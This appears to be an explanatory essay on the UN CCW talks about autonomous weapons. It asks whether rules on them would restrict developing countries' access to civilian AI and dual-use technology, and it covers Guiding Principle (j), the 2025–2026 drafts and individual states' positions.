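# Would rules on autonomous weapons restrict developing countries' access to AI and dual-use technology?

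## The principle that weapons talks should not hamper peaceful uses of AI

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and engage a target without a human carrying out those steps. Since 2014, governments have debated at the UN in Geneva whether to restrict them. Some governments warn that broad restrictions would also affect civilian artificial intelligence and could cut poorer countries off from it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many states, a large number of them developing countries, reply that the proposed rules apply to weapons, not civilian technology.

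The warning contains two claims. The first is that civilian AI would improve more slowly for everyone, because firms and laboratories would drop projects or spend money on compliance. The second is that some countries would be unable to get existing technology, because a supplier's government refused permission to ship it or the supplier decided that a small market did not justify the paperwork. Either claim can be true without the other. An export licence, the government permit a firm needs to send listed goods abroad, can keep a drone out of Kenya without delaying the engineers designing its successor. A costly testing requirement could delay those engineers without affecting sales to Kenya.

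Both claims start from the fact that civilian and military drones share much of their hardware. A drone that sprays crops carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a processor and software that can tell maize from weeds. A drone that attacks vehicles carries much the same equipment, plus an explosive charge and software trained on different images. Export officials use the term dual-use technology for goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Anyone drafting a rule on the attack drone therefore has to distinguish it from the crop sprayer by something other than its components.

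### The forum and its subject

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through protocols that its parties add over time. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says the parties held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group). India chaired its first meeting in 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's yearbook chapter on the 2019 talks, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, explains that every party may attend the Group, as may observer states,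 international organisations and campaigners.

For most of its existence, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In 2019 India suggested defining one by its ability to learn or to redefine its mission independently, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. Russia denied that autonomy was a key characteristic. By December 2025 delegations had provisionally agreed on a description, which the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records. It describes an integrated system of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target. A crop sprayer with no weapon on board falls outside this description, however advanced its software.

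The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, added an explanation on 4 September 2026, shortly before the Group adopted its final report. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The Group had considered proposals to use those two criteria but had not taken them up. A manufacturer therefore cannot take an armed system out of the description by declaring a different purpose for it.

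### Where the sentence came from

In 2018, before it had any such description, the Group drew up a list of ten "possible guiding principles". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe the list as a collection of the points on which delegations had converged. The next year, under a chair from North Macedonia, the Group dropped the word "possible" and added one principle, on the interaction between humans and machines. The CCW's parties adopted all eleven in November 2019. The added principle became letter (c), so the sentence on peaceful uses, letter (j), must already have been on the 2018 list. It carries no sponsor's name. The Group issued it as common ground, and no delegation objected strongly enough to keep it out.

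Under Guiding Principle (j), "discussions and any potential policy measures taken within the context of the CCW should ...".

The phrase "should not" in principle (j) is advice. Delegations in Geneva choose such verbs carefully, and they argued over them in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session, den Bosch explains why he dropped a whole paragraph from the draft. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Earlier that week, according to the United Nations record of that debate, Ukraine had asked for "must" instead of "should" in the provisions on biased data and software, arguing that precautions in attack are a duty, not an option. By the same reading, principle (j) expresses an expectation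 about how the parties will behave and creates no duty.

The word "hamper" sets a low and unclear bar. A ban on selling navigation chips would plainly hamper civilian use, and a form that takes an exporter an afternoon to fill in would also hamper it slightly. The principle contains no threshold and doesn't specify who decides when a measure has gone too far, so each government can judge for itself.

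Because principle (j) refers to the CCW, it covers only what the parties discuss and adopt within that convention. It does not cover export controls that governments run, alone or with other suppliers, and it would not cover a treaty negotiated in another forum. A country that cannot buy an advanced processor because the seller's government refused a licence may have a real grievance, but it cannot claim that the refusal violates principle (j).

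The principle protects "progress in or access to" peaceful uses of AI, so a measure that harmed either would violate it. This wording has made it easy for speakers to switch between the two, citing a danger to research when they are worried about imports, or the reverse.

The last phrase, "intelligent autonomous technologies", is the vaguest, and none of the other ten principles uses it. When they mention technology, they refer to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems or in weapons systems generally. The Group did not explain why it used a different term here. The term could mean robots and vehicles that act by themselves, or it could include most of modern AI, even systems that only sort images or answer questions. "Peaceful" is also vague. For example, an army's mine-clearing robot is military equipment, but most people would call its use peaceful.

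### What the principle commits anyone to

The parties affirmed the eleven principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they can still agree later on something that is hard to reconcile with any of them. Principle (j) is a political guideline that only asks the parties not to hamper peaceful uses of AI. It does not require anyone to sell, license or share anything, and it gives no state a right to receive technology or a procedure for complaints. Other international agreements have combined a restriction with a promise of cooperation, but principle (j) contains no such promise.

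Principle (j) can conflict with Guiding Principle (f), which says that states developing or acquiring new weapons in this area should consider the risk that terrorist groups will obtain them and the risk of proliferation, meaning their spread to further states and armed groups. A government that takes (f) seriously will want some control over who receives the weapons, and perhaps over who receives the components. If it extends that control far into dual-use goods, it conflicts with (j). The parties adopted both principles on the same day and did not indicate which should take precedence.

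Support for the sentence has always extended beyond countries that import technology. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a proposal by six states with advanced industries (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), repeats it word for word, with the same reservation about future discussions. These states could repeat it without changing their own export controls, which are not CCW measures.

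The principle still matters for procedural reasons. The Group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 required it to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions, as the chair reminded delegations at the United Nations session of 31 August 2026. Those conclusions include the guiding principles, which delegations still cite. That week, the United Kingdom argued that a sentence on the legal review of new weapons should stay closer to the language of Guiding Principle (e). Governments can use Principle (j) in the same way. A single objection can block agreement in the Group, so a government that dislikes a clause can say that it hampers peaceful uses, without having to prove the harm. It can then cite a principle that every delegation has accepted and withhold its consent until the clause changes.

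### The report of September 2026

The mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Group held thirty days of formal meetings on this over three years, working from the rolling text, a draft the chair revised after each round. On the last afternoon, with the wording still unfinished, he suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that allows talks to finish late but keep their official end date. The official date of adoption by consensus is therefore Friday 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement of the 128 countries to the Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.

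In den Bosch presented the result the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's next Review Conference, where the parties take stock and set new mandates. In his summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the committee's meeting, he listed a characterization of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and provisions on responsibility and accountability, but he did not mention peaceful uses.

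Other accounts of the drafting are consistent with this. The chair did not mention principle (j) when going through the revised draft on 3 September. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies the provisions of the July draft that the ICRC wanted to keep and those it wanted to add. The paper deals throughout with the weapons and their use: which are unlawful, how humans control them and how states test them.

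The agreed elements probably include no peaceful-uses clause, judging by statements from two governments. India told the preparatory committee that the elements build upon the eleven principles and make them concrete, then asked separately that any future framework not impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use. Hours before adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the report affects states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Delegations sometimes restate what a text already contains for emphasis, but more often they record an understanding because the text doesn't cover the point. These statements don't rule out a passing citation of the 2019 principles elsewhere in the report. Nothing in the chair's presentation suggests that the Group withdrew principle (j), and India treated all eleven as still in force.

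Two omissions from the draft are also relevant to access. The paragraph that in den Bosch removed on 3 September had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters, according to Austria. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities, or the risk that such systems end up in the wrong hands. A restriction on trade would probably appear in a clause on transfers, and the day before adoption the draft had no such clause.

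The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that applies to the 2019 principles.

### The mandate to 2028

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for more than endorsement, proposing negotiations with a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee in charge of the subject, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen negotiating days in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold reported both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and noted that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the issue on 29 October.

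The conference ended on Saturday 21 November 2026 with a weaker agreement. ABC News reported that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Most states had favoured a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Diplomats can take "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty or merely developing ideas for one, which is presumably why all 128 parties accepted it.

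The legal force of any outcome of the talks is therefore undecided, as is the future of principle (j). If the parties write a protocol, governments can hold out for a clause protecting civilian technology, or against one they think promises too much.

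## Which governments raise the concern and what each one wants

Russia, China, India, the United States and Türkiye have each told the UN talks that rules on autonomous weapons should not hold back civilian technology. The United States and Türkiye mainly want to protect research and industry. India also wants access to technology that other countries make. Russia has used the argument to oppose any new rules. Most developing countries, meanwhile, want a binding treaty.

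### Russia

Russia raised the concern at the Group's first meeting, in November 2017, in a paper that Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) quotes at length. Russia wrote that civilian and military autonomous systems rest on the same technologies, so it is hard to separate their development. It argued that work on the weapons might therefore restrict people's freedom "to enjoy the benefits of autonomous technologies", a phrase that could refer to progress or to access. Russia added that it was too early to restrict the weapons because no working examples existed. At the same meeting, it announced that it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation.

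Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that Russian arms companies were already claiming to develop autonomous weapons. Others at the meeting pointed to Kalashnikov, which was marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Both points are a good reply to the claim that there was nothing yet to regulate, but they don't answer the claim about shared technology, which doesn't depend on whether autonomous weapons already exist.

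By the next spring, Russia (2018) had made the concern a condition on the definition, asking in a working paper that no element of it "undermine the ongoing research in the field of peaceful robotics and artificial intelligence". Its requests went beyond civilian research. It also asked the Group to leave out existing highly automated military systems, and it opposed any discussion of drones.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia repeated the condition and offered its own definition: a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, intended for combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. This excludes civilian systems such as crop sprayers and delivery robots. In 2017, Russia had called the difficulty of separating civilian from military systems "an essential obstacle". Even after offering a definition that separated them, it saw no convincing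 reason to restrict the military ones, and it called talks even on "rules of behaviour" premature.

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It did not mention civilian technology. Two months later, Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia's case now depends little on the civilian argument, since the reasons it gave in September would all still apply if every government agreed that a treaty would not restrict civilian AI.

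### China

China's 2018 position paper asked the Group not to start from any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. The paper also described the weapons very narrowly, as lethal systems that act without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies want weapons they cannot stop, so a ban on this class would leave civilian research and most military programmes untouched.

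In September 2026 China told the preparatory committee that it supports the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW, and asked for the next mandate to be one that everyone could accept. Its short statement, in the United Nations transcript, does not mention civilian AI. The state newspaper China Daily reported in *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) that on 8 October China called at the UN in New York for more international cooperation on the peaceful use of technology. China has also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses. It seems to pursue access to technology mainly in New York and to treat the Geneva talks as a discussion of weapons.

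China also accepted the November mandate, but since that commits nobody to binding rules, its consent reveals little about what it would sign.

### India

India makes the fullest case about access. Its May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists twelve principles for any future framework. One limits regulation to "the use and effects of the system" and excludes its "constituent technology and technological inputs". Under another, access to technology for "peaceful and developmental applications must not be restricted". This is stronger than the "should not hamper" of principle (j), and the word "developmental" shows that India has developing countries in mind.

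Under this approach, a treaty could forbid an army to release an unsupervised weapon that hunts people, but not restrict the processors, image-recognition software or training data used to make it. Such a rule would not affect importers of processors, so India's distinction is a sensible way to protect civilian trade. The approach is weaker on proliferation. India calls misuse by terrorists a grave concern and wants to hold governments accountable for aiding them, yet it leaves safeguards against the weapons' spread to voluntary good practice. A government that wanted to keep attack drones from armed groups would probably want some control over components too.

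Several of India's other requests would keep military equipment outside the rules. India wants the rules to exclude all uncrewed vehicles, along with weapons already in use whose operator either approves each attack or supervises and can intervene. It also wants them to cover only lethal systems designed for use against humans, and to let each state carry them out under its own policies. India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, but using such a weapon would already be unlawful.

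The Group based its description on capability, although India had favoured design. India still praised the agreed elements as balanced in September 2026, according to the United Nations record. It repeated its warning against stigmatising emerging technologies. It also asked for more time to deliberate, including in a forum where states could compare how they apply the principles at home, but did not ask for negotiations.

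### The United States and Türkiye

Rich countries and arms exporters have also raised the concern. *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, lists about two dozen governments' commentaries on the eleven principles. The American commentary is among the most explicit on principle (j).

The United States argues in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) that "technology should not be stigmatized". India later used the word "stigmatized" too. The United States cites benefits such as driverless cars, artificial assistants, more accurate diagnoses and safer surgery, and concludes that governments should not restrict research on autonomy merely because someone could use the results in a weapon.

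The US commentary goes further than principle (j), which protects peaceful uses. The United States also wanted "defensive or other beneficial purposes" to remain unhindered, which would cover a missile-defence system, and it argued that the same technologies could save lives in war. The commentary's examples all concern what the technology can do, and it does not discuss who can buy it. The omission is unsurprising, because the United States itself licenses exports of advanced technology.

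By November 2026 the United States was arguing mainly that international law already provides a framework for warfare, and it had proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, put its understanding on research and industry on record on 4 September 2026 and added a second one. According to the United Nations transcript, it did not want anyone to read the Group's report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. It also repeated its view that the Group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

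Türkiye was probably thinking of weapons testing and accountability, where outsiders might ask to see how a system chose its target. But its second understanding is in tension with a demand for technology transfer, meaning the sale, licensing or sharing of equipment, software or know-how across borders. Suppose an agriculture ministry imports crop-spraying drones that recognise European weeds but not local ones. No export control stops the ministry, but to adapt the drones it needs the manufacturer's code or training images, and the manufacturer would rather not share either.

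This ministry needs the owner of the technology to share it, so lifting restrictions would not help. Türkiye was speaking for the owners. India and Türkiye can both endorse principle (j) as worded because it does not address sharing. If negotiators tried to turn it into a promise to transfer technology, the two governments could easily disagree.

### Whether they speak for developing countries

The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, has called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons in its papers to the Group. It has also objected to restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. These demands are compatible, because supplier governments can refuse export licences under their own laws with or without a weapons treaty. A country that resents such refusals has no obvious reason to oppose a rule on weapons, unless it expects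 suppliers to use that rule as another reason to refuse licences.

In 2017, the year Russia made its case about shared technology, Pakistan, Cuba and Ecuador repeated a demand for a ban that Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* calls long-standing. Latin American and Caribbean states called for a legally binding instrument in a communiqué issued at Belén, Costa Rica, in 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) did the same in a declaration that year, as did West African states at Freetown in 2024.

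At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, South Africa, Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, Colombia, Panama and the Philippines asked for negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. None mentioned a danger to civilian technology. Several complained that the agreed elements were too weak. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and said that merely extending the existing mandate would be unacceptable. Mexico wanted firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias. The Philippines said that autonomous weapons concern every country and should not be a matter mainly for the great military powers.

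These governments may still worry about access, but their silence about it in one debate suggests that other concerns matter more to them when they discuss weapons.

The joint statements tracked in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) show the same preference. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a working paper that November brought the total to 46. Another 26 countries joined them in March 2026, at a session where the African Group, which speaks for the CCW's African parties, backed a legally binding instrument. At the final session, Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries, four of them new supporters. That brought the total to 76 states, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

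Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, but anyone can check the public statements it counted. A more serious limit is that these countries supported versions of the text from before the final week's cuts, so their support does not count as endorsement of the final elements.

Several other totals are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Number of states | What they supported |
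|---|---|
| 76 | Negotiating on the basis of the Group's text |
| Nearly 100 | Negotiations on a legally binding ban, at the November 2026 conference |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument in general |
| 163 | The General Assembly committee's resolution of October 2026 |

The second figure comes from The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The third is the campaign's own count and includes states outside the CCW. The campaign counts only about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards' *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

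Opponents of a binding instrument speak far more often in the Geneva debate than their share of the world's governments would suggest. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the Group's March 2026 session, thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position. Russia spoke more than any other country.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the vote of 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. Support had been at a similar level for years. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted that resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal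 autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The figure of 163 needs careful reading, because a government can vote for such a text without committing itself to a treaty. The first of these resolutions, in 2023, stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to gather views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

Developing countries were among the dissenters in the 2023 committee vote of 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Nine of these thirteen governments belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so its joint position does not bind its members, though the nine are a small minority of the movement. The United States was not among the thirteen, so the list is a poor guide to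 the opposition in 2026.

India's references to "developmental applications" express a real interest that many poorer countries share, as the Non-Aligned Movement's complaint about export restrictions confirms. But most of those countries have not concluded that they should resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Poorer countries as targets

Supporters of a treaty also appeal to fairness, arguing that poorer states are more likely to be targets of autonomous weapons than makers of them. A country with no arms industry gains little from the freedom to build such weapons, but its soldiers and civilians may face them in an invasion or a civil war. If so, leaving the weapons unregulated in the name of development would benefit the makers at the expense of people in poorer states.

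Recent wars give this some support. The Straits Times reports that combatants have used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) also mentions civil wars in Africa. Neither report compares how often rich and poor countries are attacked, and most of these weapons still have some human control. Countries also don't divide neatly into makers and targets. India and Türkiye have large arms industries, Ukraine both builds attack drones and is attacked with them, and a small state facing a stronger neighbour might well want cheap autonomous weapons to defend itself.

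The argument also assumes that a treaty would restrain the countries whose weapons poorer states have reason to fear. Singapore questioned this at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations record, it said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that an instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. If Russia and the United States refused to join, a treaty could still restrain its members and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but it would give much less protection to a country facing weapons made or supplied by states that stayed out.

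## How rules on weapons could reach civilian technology

A rule on autonomous weapons could directly cover civilian technology, such as a crop sprayer, if it defined the weapon too loosely or banned research and trade that farmers also depend on. It could also affect the sprayer indirectly, by making compliance expensive or making suppliers and investors wary. Much depends on the wording. The two most important versions are the rolling text of 18 December 2025, which has a clause on making and transferring weapons, and the report that the Group adopted in September 2026, which is narrower and probably has no such clause.

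### A definition that covers components or civilian robots

The definition in the December text from the GGE on LAWS covers only a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A camera, processor or recognition program can be at most one part of such a combination, and only after someone joins it to a weapon.

The description does not mention AI. The ICRC uses a similar definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and notes that these weapons can be rudimentary and include mines. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, and software that only helps people make decisions, even if the software uses AI. A definition like this would pose little risk to importers of navigation systems.

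The December text excludes most civilian robots because it describes only weapons, but it does not define "weapon". Some farm robots identify weeds, select them and kill them with a laser, with nobody supervising. On a loose reading of "target" and "engage", these robots do everything in the description, and they fall outside it only because a weeding laser is not a weapon. An opening phrase limiting the description to the scope of the CCW, which deals with armed conflict, would also have helped exclude such robots, but in December it was still in square brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on the wording.

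The chair said on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do and not on its purpose. He was describing a combination that already includes a weapon, so a civilian sprayer would not be covered merely because the test ignores what it was designed for. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, including the manner of engagement. An air-defence gun that its crew normally fires by hand would therefore be covered if it also had a fully automatic mode. According to the United Nations record of 31 August, Ireland had opposed the words "designed to" because they would create a loophole.

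The capability test therefore covers more weapons without covering more civilian goods. An unarmed sprayer could be made into a weapon, but the definition would not cover it until someone arms it, because until then it cannot attack anything. The definition would cover a farm drone carrying a grenade, but exempting such a drone would not help farmers.

The governments that found the wording too broad were also worried about weapons. Israel welcomed the replacement of the term "functionally integrated", which it considered ambiguous and potentially broad, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. China objected to the phrase "moment of engagement". It argued that the phrase would cover many weapons that are not autonomous, because operators of passively triggered weapons, which have existed since the First World War, cannot know that moment in advance.

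The definition could come closest to covering civilian businesses when a system's parts are in different places. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, argues in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* that "integrated combination" should not imply a single physical unit, because the functions may be dispersed. In September 2026 Germany, Norway, South Africa and others favoured wording about components that "operate together". An attack drone might use a commercial satellite service for its maps and a rented server for its recognition software, and both could then count as parts of an autonomous weapon. Even so, the December rules are addressed mainly to states and parties to a conflict, and they would not stop the server company from renting machines to farmers.

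Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked delegates to keep the characterisation broad so that it would cover a wide range of weapons systems, and governments could then decide which to prohibit and which to regulate. The request could alarm exporters who don't realise that it refers only to weapons systems.

### Development bans and research

The December text prohibits certain uses of autonomous weapons and requires states to take those prohibitions into account in "design, development, and use", but it does not ban the development of such weapons in general. A weapons engineer would have to consider these limits, but a university laboratory improving image recognition would have no new duty. The adopted report removes the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

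In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a stronger rule, a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Software that detects people is also useful in cars and in mountain rescue, so weapons research overlaps with civilian research. But the proposed ban applies to weapons, so a carmaker could go on training software to recognise pedestrians.

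A harder case would be a defence ministry that pays a university to develop software for detecting people under tree cover. The ICRC's wording would forbid building a weapon that uses the software to attack people on its own, but it would not forbid the software itself. A cautious university might still turn down the grant, so some civilian research could lose military funding.

The ICRC's remaining proposals mostly concern how armies use the weapons: against which targets, for how long, over what area and under whose supervision. Under the December text, a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation. This limit on machine learning also concerns how armies use weapons, so it would not affect a sprayer that learns to recognise a new weed.

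Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) calls it "implausible" that states would accidentally prohibit sensors, computers and algorithms by adopting a treaty. It adds that representatives of the technology sector express no concern about this, and that the ban on blinding lasers had no impact on civilian technologies. Article 36 favours new rules, so it is not neutral, but the December text supports it on this point because none of the clauses would require a civilian laboratory to stop a project.

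### Transfer rules and export lists

Under the December clause, states shall "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. The clause covers only complete autonomous weapons that have no lawful use. It would not cover a drone that an army can lawfully use against tanks in an empty desert, or any of the drone's parts.

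The clause lets states keep, acquire or transfer small numbers of prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), the chair took this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Some observer delegations considered the exception a loophole.

If controls spread from weapons to components, it would probably happen when governments write a ban on transferring unlawful weapons into national law. Each government would then have to tell its customs officers what to stop. Officers can check a camera's resolution or a processor's speed, but not whether the eventual user will obey the laws of war. The government might therefore require a licence for each foreign sale of certain cameras. An official would then decide whether a particular country could buy them, perhaps with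 foreign policy in mind.

In the 2019 commentary, Article 36 accepts that the fear about access "may be a more reasonable concern" than the supposed threat to research, because states might come to treat certain technologies as dual-use and make politicised decisions about who receives them. It adds that the risk depends entirely on how states draft the instrument.

A government could use the December clause to justify listing components, but the clause does not require it to. Acheson reports that at the chair's consultation in January 2026, one delegation went further than the clause and encouraged effective oversight of the development of autonomous weapons and of the "relevant supply chains". Such a rule could apply directly to a camera maker. The request may well come up again in later talks, because it rests on the argument that decisions made during design affect whether users can comply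 with the law.

The paragraph that the chair removed on 3 September was almost certainly a later version of the December clause. It dealt with manufacturing, and the ICRC had listed it among the prohibitions. Without it, the September report probably gives export ministries no new duty relating to transfers. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the matter might become part of future negotiations, so exporters cannot assume that it has been dropped permanently.

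### The cost of testing and review

Under the December text, states "should" carry out legal reviews of autonomous weapons, test them, train their operators and reduce bias in the data. The draft report of July 2026 also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC wanted to keep these requirements, but Human Rights Watch found that the adopted report mentions none of the four. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document on the last day.

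Campaigners want these duties to be binding. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates that the section on reviews and testing should become the basis for legal rules. It noted that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires weapons reviews, so a duty to conduct them would not be new for that treaty's parties.

Binding duties would still be harder for poorer states to meet. Reviewing a weapon that chooses its own targets takes lawyers and engineers who can work together, and somewhere to test it. IANS reports that even in the negotiations, the American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations. A small defence ministry buying an autonomous weapon would probably rely on the seller for the evidence in its review. The December text encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, while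 allowing for national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye refused to read the report as requiring anyone to share source code, which suggests that buyers should not expect much more.

A poorer state could therefore find it harder than a rich one to buy autonomous weapons lawfully, which is a fair complaint about military procurement. But an agriculture ministry buying sprayers would not have to review or test anything under these rules. It might pay slightly more if its supplier also sold to armies and spread the cost of the extra paperwork over all its customers.

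### Stigma, suppliers and investors

Companies and investors can avoid a technology even when no law requires it. The AI company Anthropic does not allow customers to use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes how the US government pressed the company to change its terms in early 2026 and designated it a "supply chain risk" when it refused. There was no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the company was following its own judgement. Because its rule restricted a use rather than a country, farmers and hospitals could still buy access to Claude.

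A supplier cannot see how a processor is used after delivery, so it may apply a cruder rule and avoid certain customers or whole countries. A treaty that made autonomous weapons more disreputable could make suppliers more likely to do this.

Stop Killer Robots is trying to influence investors. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists an event the campaign held with them in Geneva on 2 September. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for binding rules, human control over the use of force and a ban on anti-personnel systems, but makes no demand about civilian robots or AI. An investor who followed it closely would avoid companies that make the weapons, but a fund with a rougher screening method might also drop companies that make cameras for them.

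AI researchers have argued that stigma against autonomous weapons could protect their field. In a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, thousands of them warned that such weapons could cause a public backlash against AI that would reduce its benefits. Stigma could also harm civilian AI. A precise rule would help in either case, because a supplier could show investors and the public that the rule didn't cover its product.

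### An example: one vision module, two customers

Suppose a European company makes vision modules, each with a camera, a small processor and recognition software, and sells some to a Zambian firm that builds crop-spraying drones. Neither the module nor the drone includes a weapon, so the December definition covers neither, and the clauses on transfer, testing and human control don't apply. The September report makes no difference at this stage.

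A year later a second Zambian firm orders the same module for attack drones. The sale is still not a transfer of an autonomous weapon, because the module is only a component. The buyer then retrains the software on pictures of armoured vehicles and mounts the module on a drone with an explosive charge. If a soldier selects a particular vehicle and the drone only follows and hits it, the drone would fall outside the definition under the chair's explanation of 4 September. If the soldier only tells the drone to look for armoured vehicles and it chooses among them, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the module was originally made for farming.

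The December text would still not forbid this drone. It calls on the army to keep the drone under human judgement and control, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to switch it off in time. The text would ban making or transferring the drone only if nobody could use it lawfully, for example because it could not tell a tank from a bus. The September report probably drops that ban, but it keeps the restrictions on unlawful systems.

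If the buyer had trained the drone to find soldiers, the ICRC's proposal would make it unlawful even to develop the weapon. If the European company's engineers had helped with the retraining, a court might decide that they had taken part in the development. The case against the company would be much weaker if it had only sold a standard module, although the details would depend on national law.

Suppose the first firm orders another two hundred modules. The European company's compliance manager now knows that Zambia has an attack-drone maker and cannot be sure the modules will stay on farms. The manager could ask for a signed statement about their use, pay for an investigation or ask the government whether the sale needs a licence. On a small order, refusing may be cheapest. If the manager refuses, the farmers will lose access to a product that engineers elsewhere keep improving, even though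 none of the clauses requires a refusal.

The manager might make the same choice today, without a treaty. A new rule would make the manager more cautious mainly if it were vague about which components it covered, or if the company's government used it to justify a new export list.

### Drafting remedies

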